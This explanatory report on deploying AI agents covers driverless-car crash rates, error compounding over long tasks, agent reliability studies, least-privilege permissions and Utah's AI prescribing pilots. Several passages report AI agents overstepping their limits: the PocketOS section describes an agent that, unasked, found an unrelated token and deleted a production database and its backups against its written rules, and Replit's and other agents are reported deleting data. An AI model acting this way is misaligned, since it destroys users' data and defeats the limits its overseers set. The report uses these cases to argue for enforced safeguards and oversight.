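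Running even a tiny business has proved harder. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and had lost money by the end of the month. Results in Anthropic's offices improved a lot with newer models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Adding a chief executive agent did not make the business safe to leave unsupervised, and any savings on wages would have to cover such losses.

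### When removing the person reduces harm

Human drivers get drunk, tired and distracted, so a machine that drives reasonably well all the time could be safer than the average person. Driverless taxis are the best test of this idea, because they have done the same job over many millions of miles and US regulators require companies to report their crashes.

Waymo's own researchers produced the latest peer-reviewed comparison of crash rates by type. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) compares Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with crash records for human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road, across 11 crash types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87%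 to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, and no crash type was significantly more frequent.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, got a similar result by another method in *Rise of the machines*, which they submitted to a journal in July. They read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They needed this step because the companies had to report even light contact, while human drivers leave many real crashes unreported. They then compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four urban areas, leaving out freeways.

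| Crashes per million miles, 2021–2024 | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that a person would report | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| With an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Involving a single vehicle | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower |
| Running into the back of another car | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | Too few to tell |

The Waymo column represents only 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, so the figures for the smaller categories are unreliable. The cyclist figure comes from three crashes. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes. None of the 64 crashes was fatal, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over that distance, so the absence of deaths is weak evidence.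 Some of the reduction in injuries is also because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty.

Evidence from other methods supports the result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, across 25.3 million miles, injury insurance claims were 92% less frequent for Waymo than for the general driving population. The reduction was 90% against only the latest human-driven cars, which have modern driver-assistance systems, so newer vehicles explain little of the gap. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types and so needs no mileage figures, finds the same pattern at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes. Waymo's advantage seems to have lasted as its service has grown. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* notes that the company passed 200 million driverless miles in February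 2026, and Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or worse per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21.

The choice of benchmark still matters, because driving through a nightlife district at two in the morning is riskier than a weekday commute. *Waymo research* (Awan, 2026) describes two further peer-reviewed Waymo studies of how time and location change the risk. Crash counts also leave out other harms. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) lists cases of driverless taxis passing school buses, blocking emergency vehicles and parking in bike lanes, and points to the traffic that empty cars add. Even so, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on these streets.

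This evidence, however, is about autonomy within a narrow task. A Waymo car does one job in places and conditions the company has chosen, and remote staff can assist it. Autonomy alone does not make cars safe. Waymo's rival Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023, the same year one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

An office agent that does a different job every hour has no record comparable to Waymo's, and there is no agreed equivalent of crashes per mile for it. The plumbing firm could imitate Waymo on a small scale by comparing the agent's mistakes with the office manager's over a few hundred reschedulings. If the agent did better, the firm could drop the approval prompt for rescheduling only. It would need a new comparison before letting the agent negotiate with suppliers.

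### Whether limits would hold

Most narrow agents, like the plumbing firm's, run on general models, so the product builder or the deployer can change their limits. A scheduling agent could become a debt-collecting agent with a new instruction and access to the accounts. This is a problem for laws that classify AI by purpose. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk tiers by intended use, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it tacitly assumes people can set a system's limits at deployment and that its risks then stay fairly stable.

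Most of the Act's duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and many agents are not in that class. In June 2026 the EU postponed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The Act also has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. Limits on the model itself are harder for a customer to remove, but they affect every product built on it, including the harmless ones. Limits in a product can be much more precise, but a competitor can build on the same model without them. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, users can probably undo restrictions in either the model or the product.

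Competition gives people a reason to remove human control. Some of the strongest critics of advanced AI agree with Gwern on this point. The website If Anyone Builds It accompanies a book on the subject. Its page *Aren’t AIs just tools?* explains that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

An example with invented figures shows how this pressure works and what could offset it. Suppose two firms each earn 10 if both keep limits on their agents. If only one drops its limits, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both drop them, each earns 7. Each firm earns more by dropping its limits whatever the other does, but when both do so, they earn less than if both had kept them. Now suppose a firm that drops its limits must expect to pay 5 for the resulting harm. It then earns 9 instead of 10 if its rival keeps limits, and 2 instead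 of 4 if its rival drops them too. Keeping the limits is now the better choice in both cases, even without an agreement between the firms.

This depends on victims being able to trace the harm and make the firm pay. Driverless cars nearly meet that condition. Teoh and colleagues observe that two notorious crashes, Cruise's and a fatal one involving an Uber test vehicle in 2018, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but insists that the pressure to adopt them will always be there. An agent that sends slightly worse advice to a million customers would attract much less attention than a crash, and the firm behind it might never pay anything.

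A country that limits agents on its own can at least control its own market. The EU's AI Act covers companies anywhere that sell AI systems in the EU, as well as systems whose output is used there. But it cannot stop a foreign manufacturer from using unrestricted agents to design a better pump and then selling it in Europe as an ordinary pump. Military uses are even harder to limit, since few governments would accept a slower missile defence than their rivals have. A country acting alone is therefore most likely to succeed with limits on services like taxis, where the harm happens at home and people can see it. If it limited how its companies do research, it would fall further behind every month that its rivals did not do the same.

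## How errors build up over long unattended work

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still be likely to spoil a long job, because it has so many chances to make one. If a plumbing firm's office manager checks the agent's work every few steps, a wrong date is easy to correct. But if the agent works alone until evening, it may have ordered a part and written to three customers by then because of that date.

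### Success over many steps

Suppose a job takes n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the job. Then:

probability of success = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of finishing a 20-step job correctly, but a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step job correctly. Moving Dan's four visits might take about 20 steps, while running the firm's bookings for a fortnight would take hundreds.

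If an agent errs with probability e at each step, and checks catch and repair a share c of the errors, a job of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. The table shows this probability for an agent with a 1% error rate.

| Length of job | No checks | Checks catch 30% of errors | Checks catch 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 82% | 87% | 96% |
| 100 steps | 37% | 50% | 82% |
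| 500 steps | 0.7% | 3% | 37% |

Checks that catch 80% of errors make a 100-step job about as safe as an unchecked 20-step job, while checks that catch 30% leave it with even odds of finishing without an error. Both figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that every repair works and that nobody mistakenly changes correct work. How many errors people catch depends on how well they can follow the agent's work.

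Whether one mistake ruins the whole job matters as much as the number of steps. If an agent answers 100 unrelated customer emails with a 99% chance of getting each one right, it will probably write about 99 good replies and one bad one, and the job as a whole has not failed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes a similar distinction, counting a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Errors compound when later steps depend on earlier ones. If the agent saves a wrong address on Monday, the plumber goes to the wrong house on Wednesday and the invoice is sent there on Friday.

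### A half-life for agents

Real tasks don't come in equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length by the time a person would need. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of work is the same however far it has got. Success then falls in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

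S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time the task would take a person, S(t) is the agent's chance of success, and h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also gives the longest task an agent can do at a higher success rate. An agent with a half-life of eight hours can do tasks of about two and a half hours at 80% success, 73 minutes at 90% and seven minutes at 99%. This matches the step formula, because eight hours contain about 69 steps of seven minutes, and 0.99 to the power of 69 is about one half.

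Ord tested the idea on METR's results for 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, while the formula predicts about a third, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. His curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's and needed one number per model instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

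### What the time horizons measure

Time horizons are measured in human working time, and an agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person. An agent left alone overnight could therefore do several human working days' worth of tasks before anyone checks on it, so the relevant t can be much larger than the number of hours the agent runs.

METR gets most of its human completion times by paying skilled professionals who don't know the project to attempt the tasks. A two-hour task is therefore closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what someone who has worked on the project for years could do. METR then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

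Faisal notes that GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of about a working week rests mostly on estimates of how long the tasks take people. Naam puts the 80% horizon of the best models available in September at 26.7 hours, which is his extrapolation rather than a METR measurement.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends using the 80% horizon to decide how much work an agent can do without review. It is a better guide than the 50% horizon, but few employers would accept one failed job in five. The 80% horizon can also get shorter when a model improves only on very hard tasks because, as METR (2026) explained in a January note, the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

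Naam estimates, according to Faisal, that the 80% horizon on real work is only about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish its researchers' tasks without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results for two task lengths. The last column shows the half-life model's prediction for the longer tasks, based on the result for the shorter ones.

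| Month in 2026 | Tasks of 2–4 human hours | Tasks of 4–8 human hours | Half-life prediction for 4–8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 5% |
| October | 46% | 35% | 21% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks than the model predicts, and they seem to do worse on short ones. A 46% success rate at around three hours implies a half-life of about 2.7 hours, which would put the 80% horizon at about 50 minutes, but Naam's figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes. The comparison is rough because each band mixes different kinds of work. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, so the type of task may matter more than its length.

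Agents also often need human help to succeed at long tasks. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI had earlier found that, over the previous six months, more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

### Why the hazard falls

Ord has since changed his mind about the constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts a newer analysis of METR's data, in which every model's hazard rate fell as the task went on. That analysis adds one parameter, k, to the formula:

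S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard, or risk of failure per minute, is constant. If k is below 1, the hazard is highest at the start and then falls. The models' k values clustered around 0.6 and changed little from older models to newer ones, while people doing the same tasks had a k of about 0.37. Newer models improved because their hazard was lower throughout the task. The table shows the difference k makes for an agent that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks.

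| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 92% | 82% |
| Success on a 16-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 3% | 16% |
| Longest task at 99% success | 7 minutes | 25 seconds |

A falling hazard improves the odds on very long tasks but makes high reliability harder to achieve on short ones. The bottom row deserves little trust, though, because with the human value of k, the same formula gives a 99% horizon of about a third of a second, which is absurd for professionals at work. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better and implies a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, and Ord concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain". The data do show fairly clearly that 99% reliability can't be inferred from a 50% score.

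One possible reason for the falling hazard is that agents repair some of their own mistakes. An agent that writes a faulty program, runs it and sees an error message can try again, so the mistake delays the job but does not ruin it. In the step formula, every mistake is final unless someone else catches it, which is too pessimistic for this kind of work.

The other explanation is that some tasks are easier per minute than others. Attempts at hard tasks tend to go wrong early, so the attempts still on track after an hour are mostly at easy ones. The average hazard would then fall even if no agent ever repaired a mistake. Ord raised this possibility in his original essay. The difference matters in practice because an agent that repairs its mistakes becomes safer to leave alone as a job proceeds, while an agent that just happened to get an easy task does not.

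METR found direct evidence that errors cluster by task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Clustering raises the success rate for a given number of errors. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right in half its jobs and 98.1% in the other half, for an average of 99%. Over 100 steps, it succeeds at about 90% of the easier jobs and 15% of the harder ones, or 53% overall, compared with 37% if the errors were spread evenly.

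But clustering also weakens checks. Rerunning the agent doesn't help with a task it always fails, and a second agent built on the same model may well make the same mistake and approve it. A checker that catches 80% of errors on average might catch nearly all the careless slips and almost none of the misunderstandings.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relation between human time and difficulty for AI. Tasks hardly got harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Any formula that assigns the same risk to every minute of human time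 will be wrong somewhere in that range.

### Consistency and severity

Two very different agents can have the same average success rate of 80%. One always succeeds at 80% of tasks and always fails at the rest. The other succeeds 80% of the time at every task, and nobody can tell which attempts will fail. A firm could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

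Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. One has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web. The other simulates an airline's customer service and has 26 tasks left after faulty ones were removed. If an agent's success rate on a task is p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent that succeeds four times out of five on every task would score 0.36.

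Consistency was low for all the models, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the settings allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning, though most still performed well when tools broke. A combined score for consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the models' confidence rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate improvement in customer service and almost none on the general tasks.

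Gains were larger on the more structured work, which gives some support to narrow deployment, but Rabanser and colleagues caution that other differences between the benchmarks could explain the gap. They also ran each benchmark with a single set of surrounding software, and their newest models predate GPT-6 Astra.

A success rate also leaves out how bad the failures are. Two booking agents might each fail once in a hundred jobs, one by leaving a visit unscheduled and the other by deleting the customer database. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent on this by multiplying the frequency of its rule violations by their severity. They keep the result out of the combined score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. In the customer-service tests, newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Severe violations were rare in the tests, but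 in real use Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it.

Rare failures matter more as unattended work gets longer. If an agent does something disastrous once in 10,000 steps on average, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in its next 10,000 steps. Noticing a mistake is not much help if the action is irreversible. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that testers separately report the severity of errors, the agent's success at recovering and the time it takes to return to safety. It also recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before testing, which makes it harder for a firm to lower its standards after seeing the results.

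### Short jobs and long ones

Dividing a long job among narrow agents makes it more reliable only when the work is checked at each handover. Without checks, five agents that each do 20 steps, with a 99% chance of getting each step right, have the same 37% chance of completing all 100 steps as a single agent. Each has an 82% chance of finishing its own 20 steps, and all five must succeed. If a perfect check comes only at the end and the agent must start again after every failure, it needs about 273 steps on average to produce one good result. With a perfect check after every 20 steps, only the failed stage has to be repeated, and the average falls to about 122. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the firm can discard a failed stage, which it cannot do if, for example, the agent has already emailed the customer.

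A narrow task is also much easier to test. If an agent completes 300 similar jobs without a failure, the firm can be about 95% confident that its success rate is at least 99%. The plumbing firm might collect 300 reschedulings in a year or two, but it will never collect 300 comparable fortnights of running the business. Even for rescheduling, the firm would need about 3,000 jobs without a failure to show a 99.9% success rate with the same confidence, and it would have to start again if the product builder switched to a new model.

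Long unattended work makes most sense where software can check each stage easily and accurately. If tests catch 99% of errors, an agent that errs at 1% of steps would complete a 500-step job 95% of the time. Programming often comes close to this, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. But tests can only check whether the agent did the task as it understood it, so an agent that misunderstands its instructions at the start can pass every test. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on its hardest software tasks in June, the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it pursued poorly chosen measures of success. METR judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

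If horizons at every level of reliability keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents will reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about two years after they reach 50% under the constant-hazard model, or about three years after with a k of 0.6. Companies that rely on the 50% figure could therefore assign agents tasks years before the agents can do them dependably. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the standard for reliability should depend on who acts on the output. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can still be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but it would be unacceptable in a job where its output takes effect without review.

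## How an agent is confined to a task

When an agent's output takes effect without review, most of the safeguards have to be in place before it starts. To confine the agent, a firm has to define the task and when it ends, then grant only the permissions the task needs, so that the agent can do little else. The firm also has to sort actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them, cap spending and time, specify which cases go to a person, and decide what evidence would justify loosening the limits.

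### Setting limits at the plumbing firm

"Sort out Dan's visits" is a poor definition of a task because the agent has to guess what counts as sorted out. A better definition is to move Dan's Thursday visits to another plumber or to another day within a week, tell each customer, and stop once every visit has a new slot or is with the office manager. Without a clear end, an agent may keep improving things, such as by rearranging the other plumbers' weeks to shorten their drives. Written scopes can be much more detailed. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft Utah law that would make hospitals record which version of each AI tool they run, which patients they use it on, who may act on its output and who is told when it fails.

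Permissions should follow the security principle of least privilege: a program gets only the access its current task requires. To move Dan's visits, the agent needs to read four customer records, edit the plumbers' calendars for the next week and text four phone numbers. It doesn't need to delete customers or open the owner's mailbox. Ideally, its access to the calendar would also end that evening. Google recommends adjusting permissions to each task instead of setting them once at installation. If the agent can run code, it needs limits on both the files it can change and the network connections it can make. Anthropic reasons that an agent with only one of these limits could escape through the other route.

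The firm can then sort the remaining actions by how bad a mistake would be and how easily someone could undo it.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm if wrong** | Holding a free slot: the agent acts alone | Texting a customer a new time: the agent acts alone, using a fixed template |
| **Serious harm if wrong** | Moving an urgent visit: the office manager approves it first | Deleting customer records: the agent has no permission |

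Actions can move between columns over time. On Wednesday evening, the office manager can easily reverse a change to an urgent visit, but not on Thursday night, when the house has already been cold all day.

Spending caps need to cover the total as well as each purchase. With a limit of £50 per order and no limit on the number of orders, 100 mistaken orders would cost £5,000. Time limits have a similar weakness, because software can do a lot of damage quickly. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, so stopping it after an hour would have made no difference. A limit of ten deletions an hour would have helped much more, because deleting that many files would have taken 200 days.

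The list of cases the agent must pass to a person might include any customer with no heating, any complaint and any visit it can't schedule within two days. The firm also has to decide what the agent should do if nobody answers. Waiting is harmless for an annual boiler service but could be dangerous for the family with the baby, so the agent might alert a second person after 15 minutes. If the list is too long, the office manager may start approving requests without reading them.

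### Why instructions are weaker than permissions

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live data its customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

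1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, which is a separate copy of a system for testing, when it met a mismatch in login credentials.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the job. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. Railway did not offer tokens with narrower permissions, so it could also delete any volume.
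4. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume contained the production data and its backups.

The deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore at the time was three months old, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway eventually recovered the data from off-site backups, according to Particle's *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

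Cursor and PocketOS had both given the agent written safety rules. One rule prohibited destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly requested them. Most people would understand that rule to cover anything as destructive as deleting the volume, although a very literal reader could argue that it did not apply because the agent used Railway, not git. An instruction works only if the model recognises that it applies, interprets it correctly and follows it every time. Permissions are enforced outside the model, so if the token had covered only web domains, Railway's servers would have rejected the command.

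When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had violated its rules. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises skepticism about such details, because some of them come from the chatbot itself. A model's explanation may not describe what caused its behaviour. The lesson about permissions holds even if the explanation is wrong, because the agent clearly had both the rules and the power to break them.

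Crane mainly blames Cursor and Railway. He is not a neutral witness, and PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could find it and had no recent backup elsewhere. But he seems right that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing". He wants confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete alone, tokens limited to particular operations and environments, and backups stored separately from the data they protect. The first two would probably have stopped this deletion, and separate backups would have made it much less damaging.

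Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar case, in which an agent with access to the production server may have wiped a finished season.

The PocketOS agent was apparently just trying to finish a routine job when it got past its limits. So even people who doubt Bengio's theory that training gives models goals of their own have a reason to want limits that hold when an agent looks for a way around them. Instructions are still useful for things that permissions cannot express, such as how to write to an upset customer, but they are a poor safeguard against actions that the firm cannot let happen even once.

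### Utah's prescribing pilot

In a more careful example from medicine, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in October 2026 in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Practising medicine normally requires a state licence, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax some state rules for a limited time while it studies the results. Nolla must send the office monthly reports on things like patient numbers and outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

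The system treats only adults in Utah, does not cover severe acne, and offers only topical treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the system uses images of the face and structured clinical data to select from treatment pathways approved in advance, and cannot make up a treatment. This limits the harm from a wrong prescription to what a listed treatment could do to someone who shouldn't have it. Patients check in weekly, and those who don't get the results they want or who need a medicine that isn't topical move to a clinician.

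Doctors' involvement decreases in three stages, according to the company's description quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system has referred to a person. ASCO AI in Oncology's account differs slightly, describing one doctor in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

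The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the system and the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. This is a good model for other deployers, since the company cannot widen the limits just because things seem to be going well.

Utah has used similar stages for AI systems that renew existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes the stages for one system, which the company Doctronic runs for chronic conditions such as diabetes. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the stages of a pilot for psychiatric medicines.

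| Pilot | Doctors check before release | Doctors check every case afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | 10% each month |
| Doctronic, renewals for chronic conditions | First 250 renewals in each drug class | No such stage | About 10%, at random |
| Psychiatric renewals | First 250 cases, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 cases, with over 99% agreement | Monthly samples |

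Nolla's pilot has the smallest first stage and a lower threshold for agreement than the psychiatric pilot. That is reasonable if acne creams are much less dangerous than psychiatric medicines. But Nolla's system chooses a new treatment, while the other two only continue treatments that a doctor chose.

Despite these limits, Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot in April, but the state declined, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter recommending the suspension.

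Under the draft Utah law, review would be meaningful only if a clinician evaluated the specific output for the specific patient before it reached the patient, and had the authority to reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it would not count. By this definition, Nolla's system has no meaningful review after its first stage. Utah could still allow the system, but only under a temporary agreement like the one it has now.

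### What a clean record proves

As with the steps of a long job, a system that makes a harmful error with probability p in each independent case has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n cases without one. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The table shows this bound for several numbers of cases, along with the chance that a harm affecting one patient in 1,000 would not appear at all.

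| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |

Even if the first stage of the Nolla pilot is free of errors, the true error rate could therefore still be about 3%, or 300 patients in 10,000. After 500 cases without an error, it could still be about 60 in 10,000. These rates may be acceptable for mild skin irritation, but not for a life-threatening reaction. A few hundred cases are too few to show that a system capable of serious harm is safe, so the deployer has to rely mainly on limiting what the system can do. Nolla's short list of treatments probably protects patients more than its first 100 approvals do.

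The pilot's threshold for agreement, 95 of the first 100 cases, also allows for some disagreement. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier real-world cases. If the true rate is 96%, doctors should disagree about four times in the first 100 cases. A test of this size is imprecise, and a system with a true agreement rate of 93% would have a 29% chance of reaching the threshold. Two good doctors might choose different creams, so a disagreement isn't necessarily an error. Agreement doesn't prove that a prescription is right either, especially if the doctor has seen the system's recommendation first.

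Checking a sample protects much less against new faults. Suppose an update causes a subtle error in 1% of prescriptions. If a doctor reviews a random 10%, about 1,000 prescriptions will go out on average before the doctor sees a faulty one, and about ten of them will be faulty. Also reviewing every case with a side effect would catch some faults sooner, but only if patients notice a problem and report it.

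All of these figures hold only if future cases resemble past ones. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that he hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13, and the company is exploring birth control. A clean record with acne in adults would be weak evidence about acne in teenagers, and almost no evidence about contraceptives. Doctronic's pilot deals with this by requiring 250 checked renewals for each class of drug.

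### Operating conditions for cars and agents

A self-driving car's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it may drive itself, which can include the area, types of road, speed, weather and time of day. If a driverless taxi meets conditions outside its domain, it has to reach a safe state, usually by pulling over, without relying on a passenger to take the wheel. Extending the domain to a new city or to snow requires new evidence of safety.

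The same idea can describe other systems.

| | Driverless taxi | Nolla's system | Plumbing firm's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive a passenger to a destination | Choose a topical acne treatment | Move a sick plumber's visits |
| Stated conditions | Approved streets and weather | Adults in Utah without severe acne | Routine visits in the next week |
| Outside the conditions | A flooded road | A patient who needs tablets | A customer with no heating |
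| What happens then | The car stops somewhere safe | A clinician takes over | The office manager decides |

Software can check many of a car's conditions directly, for example by comparing its position with a map and measuring its speed. But the plumbing firm's agent may have to read a free-text note to find out that a visit is urgent. If it misunderstands the note, it will handle the visit badly and also fail to recognise that the visit is outside its domain. The firm could avoid some of these mistakes by adding a box to each customer record that staff tick when someone is vulnerable. Ordinary software could then stop the agent from moving those visits, however the model interprets the note. Nolla's use of structured clinical data probably makes its conditions easier to check in the same way.

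Stopping is also a better fallback for a car than for an office agent. A parked car is usually safe, but an agent that stops halfway through arranging Dan's visits may leave two plumbers booked for one house and none for another.

### Setting limits before the agent acts

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue on philosophical grounds that most oversight should be done in advance. Their example is a secretary agent that manages professional correspondence for the head of a research group. It drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, and it handles dozens of items an hour. If the head approved every item, she would lose the time she hoped to save. If she only reviewed general patterns at the end of the month, she might find that the agent had already offended a collaborator or revealed unpublished work.

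They propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, containing rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must refer something to her. The agent works within this agenda. Afterwards, she inspects the agent's records and reasons and revises the agenda for next time. She still steps in during the work, but mostly when one of her conditions requires it.

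The proposal draws on research into how people supervise automated machinery. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided a supervisor's role into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, because attention drifts and people get used to odd readings. It also conflicts with an agent's purpose, which is to free people from watching. Baum and colleagues therefore put more weight on planning, teaching and learning.

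Managers already delegate to people in roughly this way, setting goals beforehand and judging results afterwards. But a new employee brings professional training, picks up unwritten rules from colleagues and can say whether they understand why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that people can't rely on an AI agent for any of this, so they have to state their broader purposes explicitly.

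They distinguish between immediate reasons, such as the need to brake now, and broader ones, such as the wish to get home safely. A self-driving car could handle every junction perfectly and still ignore its passenger's wish for a careful journey. A system "tracks" a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The plumbing firm can test this fairly easily by giving the agent two copies of Thursday's schedule, identical except that one has a request for a new tap in place of the note about the baby. If the agent moves the visit to the following week in both cases, it isn't tracking the firm's commitment to vulnerable customers.

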